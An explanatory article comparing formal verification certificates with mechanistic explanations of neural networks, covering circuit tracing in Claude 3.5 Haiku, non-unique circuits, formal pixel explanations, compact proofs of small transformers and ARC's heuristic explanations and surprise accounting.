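The network y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) has a certificate that y ≤ 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. It also has a mechanistic explanation. The first unit computes how far x1 exceeds x2 and the second computes how far x2 exceeds x1, so their sum is the distance between the inputs.

| | Certificate for y ≤ 1 | "The network computes a distance" |
|---|---|---|
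| Inputs covered | Every pair between 0 and 1 | Every pair of numbers, if the claim is right |
| Certainty | Depends on the checker and the query | Depends on how somebody tested the claim |
| Causes named | The input limits with non-zero multipliers | What each unit contributes and how the two combine |
| Prediction outside the region | None | For example, y = 2 at x1 = 2, x2 = 0 |
| Use for changing the network | A verifier usually has to search again | Shows what many changes will do |

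Suppose the inputs can now range from 0 to 2. The explanation predicts that y = 2 when one input is 2 and the other is 0, so an engineer learns where the rule fails. The certificate does not apply to these inputs. Repeating the old calculation with the new limits proves y ≤ 2, but not that any inputs produce y = 2.

Now suppose the inputs stay between 0 and 1, but an engineer doubles the second unit's weight in the output, so that y = h1 + 2h2. The explanation implies that the network now outputs twice the distance whenever x2 is larger, so the output reaches 2 at x1 = 0, x2 = 1. Without the explanation, the engineer would have to rerun a verifier to find this violation.

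A wrong explanation can look as good as a right one. Someone who tried only the values 0 and 1 might conclude that the network computes exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, because all four combinations fit. The XOR account even implies y ≤ 1, since a truth value is never above 1, but it gives no sensible answer for inputs of 0.5 and 0, where the network outputs 0.5. The certificate covers the values between 0 and 1 as well as those four combinations.

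### Tracing circuits in a language model

Language models are too large to understand by inspection. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict one token at a time. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token. A single unit in an MLP usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity alone reveals little.

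Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method from the AI company Anthropic that much current work follows:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs. Its units are called features. Training penalises activity, so only about a hundred features are active at each token.
2. For one prompt, put the features in place of the MLPs, hold the attention patterns fixed, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. On that prompt, the result gives exactly the original model's output.
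3. Draw a graph with an arrow from one feature to another wherever the first affects the second. The strength of the arrow is the first feature's activity times the weight that connects them.
4. Remove the nodes that hardly affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour.
5. Label each remaining feature by reading passages of text that activate it, and group features with related labels.
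6. Suppress or strengthen a group in the original model, and compare the effect with what the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". The graph contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce the answer, and a shortcut that skips Texas. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento". Changing the supposed cause changed the outcome in the predicted way, which is the kind of evidence Woodward's account of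 explanation requires.

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues measured some of what is missed in a smaller, 18-layer model. Without the error terms, the features led to the same next token as the original model on only 50% of test prompts. In one example graph, features and prompt tokens supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error term.

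The gaps in a graph can fall where a safety engineer would want to look. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a strangely spelled request to write malware, but almost every node on the words of the request was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so when the model correctly picked 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how it recognised the right option. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, adds attention to the graphs but lists many open questions about it.

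Researchers can also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues checked some of their labels on two-digit addition, where they could run all 10,000 sums. They had labelled one feature as representing any sum that ends in 5, but found that it represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Few other topics allow so complete a check. The features might also reach the right output by a different route from the original model's. Suppressing a feature had similar effects in the feature-based model and the original one layer later, but the differences grew in later layers.

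Researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) provides an open software library that its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that also take images. In the vision-language work, human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph.

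Each graph covers a single prompt, so the Dallas graph does not establish how the model would answer a differently worded question. The distance explanation covered every input because the network was tiny and its function simple. Explaining why a model never reveals a password would require an account that also holds for prompts nobody has written yet. Certificates provide that kind of coverage, but only for much smaller networks.

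### Several circuits for one network

A circuit can match a network's behaviour perfectly without settling how the network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, small enough that they could test every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR. That makes about 45,500 explanations for one network, most of them incompatible with each other.

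Starting with a formula and looking for it in the network did not yield a single explanation either. The researchers wrote down two different formulas for XOR and searched the network for places where each step could be happening. They tested each match by changing the value at that step in both the formula and the network, then comparing the outputs. Both formulas passed perfectly, in 159 different placements.

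As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. The count fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, though only up to four. A large model that makes full use of its units may therefore have fewer explanations, but nobody has yet shown this.

Proofs are not unique either, as the two proofs for the two-input network showed, but this does no harm because both establish only that y ≤ 1. Two circuits that reach XOR through different gates, however, are conflicting accounts of what happens inside the network. This matters in practice because an engineer who disables one circuit to remove an unwanted behaviour may find that another still produces it, just as the car's second brake circuit works when the first fails.

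Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, an explanation that lets people predict and control a network might be good enough even if it isn't the only one. That standard is reasonable for many engineering purposes, but accepting it means giving up the claim to have found the mechanism. The researchers also suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving out each component. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation.

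In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that small changes to the input data or search settings led to vastly different circuits. They call for researchers to routinely report how stable their circuits are.

### A valid proof that rests on a poor reason

A proof covers a whole region of inputs, while an explanation shows what a network relies on. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023) examines what the proofs themselves rely on, in the case of image classifiers. These proofs show robustness, meaning that the network keeps giving the correct answer when every pixel of an image changes by up to a small amount.

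Banerjee and colleagues look at the units just before the network's last layer, which scores each possible answer by taking a weighted sum of those units' outputs. For each unit, the verifier computes an interval that contains every value the unit can take in the region. They call this interval a proof feature. A network can have hundreds of them, so they look for a small set that is sufficient, meaning that the verifier can still prove robustness after they set the other units' weights in the last layer to zero.

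Finding the smallest such set would take too long, because d features have 2^d possible subsets. The SuPFEx method first gives each feature a priority equal to the size of its weight in the final comparison times the largest absolute value in its interval. It then keeps the half with the highest priorities and runs the verifier. If the proof still succeeds, SuPFEx permanently discards the other half. If the proof fails, it permanently keeps the top half and searches the other half for more features. With repeated halving, the number of verifier runs grows only with the logarithm of d.

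Suppose the score for "3" minus the score for "8" is a − b, where a lies between 3 and 4 and b lies between 0 and 1. The difference is at least 3 − 1 = 2, so the answer stays "3". The priorities of a and b are 4 and 1, so SuPFEx keeps a and prunes b. Without b, the difference is at least 3, so a alone is sufficient to prove the answer.

This case also shows a limit of the method. If b could reach 5, the original network could get the image wrong, since 3 − 5 = −2, yet a would still pass the test. The features that SuPFEx keeps support a proof about the pruned network, but the proof for the original network also depends on b staying small, which the short list leaves out.

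Banerjee and colleagues applied SuPFEx to networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), using 500 test images for each network. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, they permitted a change of 0.02 for MNIST and 0.2/255 for CIFAR-10. They studied four training methods: standard training; adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network; certified training, which makes robustness easier to prove; and a combination of adversarial and certified training. The table shows how many images the verifier proved robust and the average number of features before and after pruning.

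| Training | MNIST images proved | MNIST features | CIFAR-10 images proved | CIFAR-10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 297 | 256 → 2.2 | 255 | 100 → 10.4 |
| Adversarial | 410 | 1,000 → 5.6 | 235 | 100 → 8.0 |
| Certified | 482 | 128 → 5.8 | 265 | 256 → 5.3 |
| Combined | 447 | 250 → 7.4 | 265 | 250 → 9.1 |

To see what the most important feature depended on, the researchers drew 100 random images from the region and averaged how strongly each pixel affected the feature. They counted background pixels as spurious and pixels on the digit or object as meaningful. In standard networks, the top feature responded to both meaningful and spurious pixels. Adversarial training removed much of the response to spurious pixels. Certified training removed most of it but also some of the response to meaningful pixels, while the combined method kept more of the meaningful response. A second,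 less precise verifier picked the same top feature in at least 97.8% of the cases that both could prove, so the pattern does not seem to depend on which verifier is used.

The proofs for the standard networks are as valid as the others. Inside the region, each background pixel can change by only a tiny amount, so a network that relies on the background is safe there. Outside the region, the same object could appear against a different background, and the network might lose the cue that led to its correct answer. The specification does not cover this case, so a checker cannot detect the problem.

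A network from certified training can become robust by ignoring most of its input. One that answered "3" to everything, for example, would be perfectly robust on every picture of a 3. A robustness proof therefore cannot show whether the network recognises the digit.

The researchers judged the pixel maps by eye and assumed that background pixels are irrelevant, which weakens the comparison. Work on provable explanations gives a reason to doubt that assumption, at least for digits.

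### Which inputs settle the answer

An abductive explanation is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the network's answer, whatever values the other inputs take. It is minimal if the guarantee fails as soon as anyone removes an input from the set. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, give an example with three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden units:

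- h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3)
- h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3)

The network answers c1 if h1 ≥ 4h2, and c2 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 3), h1 is 5 and h2 is 0, so the answer is c1. Fixing x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 guarantees this answer, because x2 would have to exceed 4 to switch on the second unit. Fixing only one of them is not enough. If only x3 = 3 is fixed, the input (0, 4, 3) gives h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, and the answer becomes c2. The minimal explanation is therefore {x1, x3}.

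*VeriX* (Wu, 2024) describes a Stanford University tool that applies this idea to images. The tool finds a minimal set of pixels for which no small change to the remaining pixels can alter the prediction. For a handwritten 2, the set included black background pixels as well as white pixels on the digit. For example, the network needed the left side to be free of white to rule out a 0. Some of the background that Banerjee and colleagues count as spurious in MNIST may therefore help the network identify the digit. Their assumption is more plausible for photographs, where the background is often unrelated to the object.

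Wu also applied VeriX to a network that uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. The explanations included the painted lines and bare tarmac at the bottom of the picture, where the absence of a line is informative. Other explanation methods can miss such evidence. Anchors, which looks for sufficient image segments without a formal guarantee, produced an explanation for a "keep right" sign, but when Wu replaced the rest of the picture, the network answered "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

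A VeriX explanation proves which pixels are enough, but doesn't show how the network uses them. In the three-input example, the set {x1, x3} does not reveal that these inputs keep the second unit switched off. The sets can also be large. In a 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, who have a method of their own, VeriX explanations for MNIST averaged 472 of the 784 pixels. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, a successor that makes the explanations smaller and faster to compute.

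### Extracting a reason from the proof

An abductive explanation fixes inputs at exact values. Kolárik and colleagues use Craig interpolation to extract a more general condition from the proof. Given two groups of facts that contradict each other, this technique produces a condition that follows from the first group, contradicts the second, and mentions only variables they share.

For the three-input network, the first group contains the input values (1, 1, 3). The second group contains the network, the limits on its inputs, and the assumption that the answer is not c1, which means 4h2 > h1. The groups share only the inputs, so the result is a condition on inputs that guarantees the answer c1.

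The Farkas multipliers from the two-input example show where the condition comes from. If the second unit is inactive, h2 = 0, and the supposition requires h1 to be negative, which is impossible. If it is active, the facts combine as follows:

4(x1 + x3 − 4) + 4(4 − x2) + 4(x2 − x1 − x3 − h2) + (4h2 − h1) + h1 = 0.

The left side is always 0, but the supposition would make it positive, because 4h2 − h1 would be above zero and no other term can be negative. Only x1 + x3 − 4 uses the particular input's values, so the contradiction holds for every input with x1 + x3 ≥ 4. This condition is the explanation. It covers far more inputs than {x1, x3} did, and it also indicates the mechanism, because x2 is at most 4 and so the second unit stays off whenever x1 + x3 is at least 4.

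A different proof gives a different explanation. One that also uses the formula for h1 leads to the condition 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 16, which covers more inputs. For some of them, the second unit is active but too weak to change the answer, so the simple reason no longer applies to every input covered. The most general condition, 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2, holds for exactly the inputs that the network assigns to c1. It is complete, but as an explanation it only restates what the network does. For a large network, such a restatement would be far too long to read.

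Kolárik and colleagues built SpEXplAIn, a tool that extracts such conditions automatically. Users can choose between stronger and weaker conditions, or generalise over selected inputs only. The guarantee holds for every choice, but the interpolation algorithms offer little control over the form of the result, which is usually a set of inequalities that mix several inputs. People need a picture or further simplification to understand a condition on hundreds of pixels.

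### Asking about one dangerous mistake

VeriX protects the answer against every alternative, but some mistakes matter more than others. Confusing a stop sign with a 60 km/h sign is much more dangerous than confusing it with a "no passing" sign. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, therefore let the user name the mistake to guard against. Their tool, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects the score of the dangerous answer. It then finds the largest number of pixels, counting from the top of the ranking, that can all change by a set amount without that answer overtaking the correct one.

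The result is a statement of the form "even if these pixels change, the network will not mistake the stop sign for the 60 km/h sign." On German traffic signs, the explanations averaged 31 features and took 47 seconds, compared with 765 features and 1,536 seconds for VeriX. Changing the chosen features in the worst permitted way also moved the network much further towards the dangerous answer than changing VeriX's did, which is expected because they were chosen for that purpose.

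However, the two tools prove nearly opposite things. VeriX holds the pixels in the explanation fixed and lets the others change, and ViTaX does the reverse. A set of pixels that hardly affect the network would easily pass ViTaX's formal test. The claim that the chosen pixels matter therefore comes from a heuristic ranking, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different ranking could give a different set. The result counts as an explanation because the pixels matter, but the proof shows only that the changes to them are safe.

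### Circuits that come with proofs

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply proof to the internal parts of a network. They use the α,β-CROWN verifier to find circuits whose output provably stays close to the full network's for every input in a region. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input, then use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

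They compared this with the usual approach, which tests a circuit only on sample inputs. The networks classified digits, photographs and traffic signs, or guided a taxiing aircraft. Of the circuits that passed on samples, between 9.5% (for the aircraft network) and 46.5% (for the photographs) stayed close throughout the region. All the proved circuits stayed close, and they were only slightly larger. For the aircraft network, they averaged 6.8 components instead of 5.8. Finding a proved circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the sampling method.

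Another doubt about circuits is that researchers usually set the parts of the network outside the circuit to zero or to their average value, which may be unlike anything that occurs when the network runs. Hadad and colleagues can instead prove that a circuit works for every combination of values that those parts take as the input varies over a region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages met this standard.

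These proofs settle whether a circuit matches the network, but not whether it is the only one that does. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of six components whose outputs combine by XOR to give x2. One component computes x2 by itself and so forms one circuit. Two others, which compute x1 and x1 XOR x2, together give x2 and form another. Both circuits match the network on every input, and neither would if any part were removed. A preference for small circuits would favour the single component, but it would not show that the pair plays no part in the network's computation.

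The proofs also don't show what the components mean. A proved circuit for a photograph is a list of numbered filters, and somebody still has to find out what each filter detects. The method depends on verifiers that cannot yet handle the most capable models, so nobody could apply it to the Dallas circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers have also tried the reverse, using their knowledge of a network's mechanism to write a proof much shorter than a check of every input.

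## Do shorter proofs explain more?

Running a small network on every possible input proves how often it is right, but doesn't require knowing how it works. That knowledge would let someone skip most of the runs, so a shorter proof may show a better understanding of the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using networks small enough to check in full.

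### Finding the largest of four numbers

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 transformers, each trained from a different random starting point to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Transformers are the type of network behind language models, and these were about as simple as transformers get, with a single attention layer and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

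All the models work in much the same way. The attention layer takes a weighted average of information from the four positions, giving larger numbers more weight. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so for the input 20, 21, 23, 18, the 23 gets about 90% of the weight and the 21 about 8%. Each number then raises the score of the matching answer in proportion to its weight, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

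The margin is smallest when the numbers are close together. Next to three 22s, a single 23 gets just over half the weight. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one input in 7,000 has all four numbers that small.

### From mechanism to proof

Every theorem in the study gives a lower bound b on the fraction of all inputs that a model gets right. This is weaker than a safety proof, which has to rule out every violation. Each theorem's proof has two parts. The first is an argument, worked out by hand, that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this type. The second is the record of a computer running that calculation on one model's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record. They devised 102 such calculations, or proof strategies.

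The brute-force strategy runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. It finds the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 operations, or 140 trillion.

A second strategy, which they call cubic, uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. The earlier input 20, 21, 23, 18, for example, is a mixture of simpler ones, such as 20, 20, 23, 18 and 21, 21, 23, 18. Gross and colleagues prove that if a model of this type gets all the simpler inputs right, it also gets the mixture right. The calculation only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), which leaves roughly 64^3 combinations, or 262,144. Order hardly matters, so the calculation can assume the worst order for each combination without losing much.

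The sub-cubic strategies use more of the mechanism. A number well below the largest gets little weight whatever the last number is, so the calculation groups these numbers together and assumes the worst case within the group. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest for this to work, the calculation counts the input as a mistake.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
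|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.9531 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |

The last column gives each proof's unexplained dimensionality, the researchers' measure of how much the proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of values someone would still have to look up to know the model's behaviour, after accepting all the structure the proof relies on. The brute-force proof relies on no structure, so someone would have to look up 64 scores, one for each possible answer, for each of 2^24 inputs, or 2^30 values in total. The cubic proof treats the model as five tables, which record things such as how strongly each number attracts attention and what each number contributes to each answer. Together the tables have 12,800 entries, which rounds to 2^14.

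Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. The researchers also seemed to have the least understanding of the parts of the model for which they could not shorten the proofs. For example, they knew that the model copies numbers, but not how its weights do this so efficiently, and every proof had to work through the whole copying table.

Knowing the mechanism saves more computation as the inputs get longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which is 2^70 times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. With the cubic strategy, proving an average accuracy of 88.4% took under two minutes.

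### Why the shorter proofs prove less

The sub-cubic proof is far shorter than the brute-force proof, but it guarantees only 70% accuracy for models that are almost always right. Much of this gap comes from assuming the worst about several things at once, even when they can't all happen together.

Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, f and g. When f is 0, g lies between 9 and 11, and when f is 10, g lies between −1 and 1. The sum is therefore never below 9, but adding the lowest value of each part gives a lower bound of 0 + (−1) = −1, which is correct but useless. Someone who knows that g depends mainly on the same thing as f can first add g's average for each value of f to f itself. This gives 10 in both cases, and the rest of g is never below −1, so the sum is at least 9. Gross and colleagues used this trick wherever they expected it to help, based on their knowledge of the model. Without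 it, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9%, at about the same length.

The trick needs a known pattern, and some of what remains in a trained network has no pattern anyone can find. For example, 100 small errors of size 0.1 might add up to disturb a score. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 1. A proof that can't rule out all of them having the same sign has to allow for a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 3, the model is almost always correct, but the proof fails.

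Errors that pass through several steps can grow much faster, because each step may amplify earlier errors. In these models, the attention table is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues could safely replace the whole table with its one dominant pattern, in which larger numbers get more weight. When they instead simplified the matrices one by one and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Multiplying the matrices out would have avoided this, but they were simplifying the matrices to skip that calculation.

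The quality of an explanation also affects the bound. Among proofs that replaced the attention table with its dominant pattern, the guarantee was usually higher for models that followed the pattern more closely. Across all the strategies, however, proofs that used more understanding gave lower guarantees, because they also left out more detail. A fair comparison therefore has to consider both length and tightness, since a better explanation should permit a tighter bound at the same length or a shorter proof of the same bound.

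### How a network adds on a clock face

The researchers in the study above wrote their proofs after they had understood the model, and they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) learned more from the method in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They studied small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11.

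Earlier researchers had worked out most of the algorithm. If the numbers 0 to 58 are spaced around a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. The network averages the positions of its two inputs, which gives a point inside the circle at half the required angle. The MLP then doubles the angle. The network does this for several ways of spacing the numbers around the circle and combines the results. Researchers knew that the MLP doubles the angle because they had run it on every input, but nobody had explained how it does so.

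A proof that runs the MLP on every input is brute force again, so Yip and colleagues looked for one whose length grows only with the size of the network. To find it, they had to work out what the 512 units do. They discovered that each unit responds to the input at one angle and affects the output at another, which is almost exactly twice the first. Together the units perform a standard method of numerical integration. Each one contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the total area is the function of the doubled angle that the network needs.

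This explanation makes a short proof possible. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the width of a rectangle limits how far its area can be from the true area, whatever the inputs are. The resulting bounds on the relative error ranged from 48% to 70%, compared with true errors of 3% to 5%. Much of the gap exists because rectangles that are too crowded partly make up for sparse ones nearby, and the researchers found no computationally efficient way to calculate this effect.

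They also explained how the network answers correctly when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, where their average is near the centre and carries almost no information about the angle. A weaker component in the same units, at twice the main frequency, supplies the missing signal.

### Rival explanations of the same network

A harder test arose when two teams explained the same kind of network differently. The network takes two rearrangements of five objects and finds the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so the network has 14,400 possible inputs. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that its units sort rearrangements into sets, such as all those that move the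 second object to fourth place, and use these sets to narrow down the answer.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, judged such explanations by the proofs they made possible. Their method has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation claims.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score leads the others in the idealised network.
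3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than that limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because the third step compares the idealised network with the real one. The explanation therefore has much the same role as the certificate from an untrusted verifier.

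Neither of the earlier explanations led to a useful guarantee. The set-based explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for all 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained, and the matrix-based one did not specify what the ReLUs were doing. Wu and colleagues then found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors, and each unit corresponds to a pair of these vectors. Units that fit this description also have the properties the earlier teams noticed, so the new explanation largely combines the old ones.

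It also makes the idealised network highly symmetrical, so checking one input is enough to cover all 14,400. The full calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks that failed departed from the explanation, for example by leaving out some pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

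Stander and colleagues had run experiments that changed the networks' internal values, and the results were compatible with their explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on a network that could not work as the explanation described and got similar results. In this case, a proof supported an explanation more strongly than such interventions did, although interventions are the main evidence for explanations of large models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

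A poor guarantee is much weaker evidence against an explanation, because the fault may lie in how someone translated the informal explanation into a calculation. Wu and colleagues concede that their translation of the set-based account may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

Other researchers compare explanations without using proof length. Sun and Toneva, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and give an algorithm for estimating this equivalence. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as an open question whether a network should have only one correct explanation.

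### What makes an explanation good?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, ask more generally how to choose between explanations of a network. They first set conditions for an explanation to count as valid. It must be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace an unbroken chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false. They then collect from the philosophy of science a list of virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The main ones are:

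| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the observed data probable |
| Precision | It makes narrow predictions that rule out a lot |
| Unification | It connects observations instead of treating each one separately |
| Simplicity | It has a short description |
| Fruitfulness | It correctly predicts data that were not available when someone proposed it |
| Being hard to vary | No small change would improve its accuracy by more than it adds in complexity |
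| Lawfulness | It appeals to general laws or principles |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues of an explanation. Comparing four methods, they find that compact proofs take account of many of the virtues. A more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound, a simpler one gives a shorter proof, and a useful bound generally requires a causal explanation. Jaburi is also an author of the paper on rearrangements, so the assessment is not independent, but the reasons for it are easy to check.

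Under this framework, an explanation can also be valid but bad. When the two-input network from earlier sections receives 0.7 and 0.2, the first unit computes 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, the second outputs 0, and the sum is 0.5. A record of these steps names real parts of the network and traces every cause. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it is even a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. But the record is as complicated as the network, each input needs its own, and it predicts nothing new. For a language model, it would contain billions of multiplications.

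Compact proofs don't test fruitfulness very well. Each guarantee applies to a fixed set of inputs, so an explanation can support a compact proof even if it fails on other inputs. An engineer who wants to know what a network will do in unfamiliar conditions needs evidence from outside that set.

### Short proofs that explain little

The shortest proof in the study by Gross and colleagues establishes an accuracy of at least 0%. It needs no calculation and explains nothing, so length is worth comparing only between proofs of the same or similar statements.

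Even when two proofs establish the same statement, the shorter one can be less informative. The shorter proof that the two-input network's output is at most 1 uses straight lines instead of a case split, but it doesn't reveal that the two units are never active together. Its upper limit is also 1 for every input, so, unlike the multipliers in the longer proof, it doesn't show where the output comes close to the limit.

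The transformer results contain a similar exception. Simplifying the attention table halved the unexplained dimensions of the sub-cubic proof, from 2^13 to 2^12, but made the proof slightly longer because the simplification also had to be checked. The overall trend is also less impressive than it looks. Unexplained dimensions are values that the proof has to look up, and each lookup takes operations, so proof length and unexplained dimensions would rise and fall together to some extent even if neither had much to do with understanding.

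Counting operations also leaves out the part of a compact proof that people are most likely to learn from. The theorem about mixtures of inputs lets the cubic proof skip almost all the inputs, yet it adds practically nothing to the measured length. Replacing the argument with one that nobody could follow would have left the count the same. None of these studies tested understanding more directly by asking people to read the proofs and then predict what a network would do.

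The studies better support a narrower claim, that trying to shorten a proof is a good way to discover what one has not understood. This led Yip and colleagues to the rectangles and Wu and colleagues to the missing structure. In both cases, though, people made the discovery by studying the weights, and the finished proof confirmed it.

All of this evidence comes from networks with one layer or one hidden layer, trained on tasks with an exact mathematical definition. A large language model has many layers in which errors can compound, and for most of its tasks nobody can write down the right answer to every input. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach can scale, and that the answer largely depends on whether interpretability can. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a commentator's account of the field, gives some reason for doubt, reporting that interpretability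 methods that had worked on artificially simple systems failed on real language models.

### Is proof too strict a standard?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, concluded from it that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof has to assume the worst case for it.

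These interactions often don't matter because they follow no pattern, but it is very hard to prove that there is no pattern. For instance, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros because they know of nothing that would make zeros more or less common than other digits, but nobody has proved it.

ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which are formal estimates that assume there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out. For example, the estimated frequency of each digit in π is 1/10. If someone discovers a pattern in the digits, the estimate changes, whereas a correct proof never needs revision. Interpretability researchers already reason like this informally. When they find that one unit detects curves and passes the result to another, they assume that no third unit cancels the signal unless they have seen one that does.

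ARC tried the approach on the transformers that find the largest number. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of assuming the worst, and its estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proved bounds. This helps with understanding typical behaviour, but it is risky for safety because a rare and dangerous exception may be structure that nobody has pointed out yet.

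### Surprise accounting

Proofs can be compared by length and tightness, but these have different units, and a heuristic explanation proves no bound at all. ARC's alternative is surprise accounting, which measures everything in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss. The total for an explanation has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

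An explanation's score is the sum of two parts. The first is the number of system features the explanation has to point out. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew only those features. A lower total means a better explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top half combines the inputs, layer by layer, into one value. The bottom half has the same layout and inputs, and a final OR gate joins the two halves. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

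| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss that happened to come up TRUE, which makes 256 bits.

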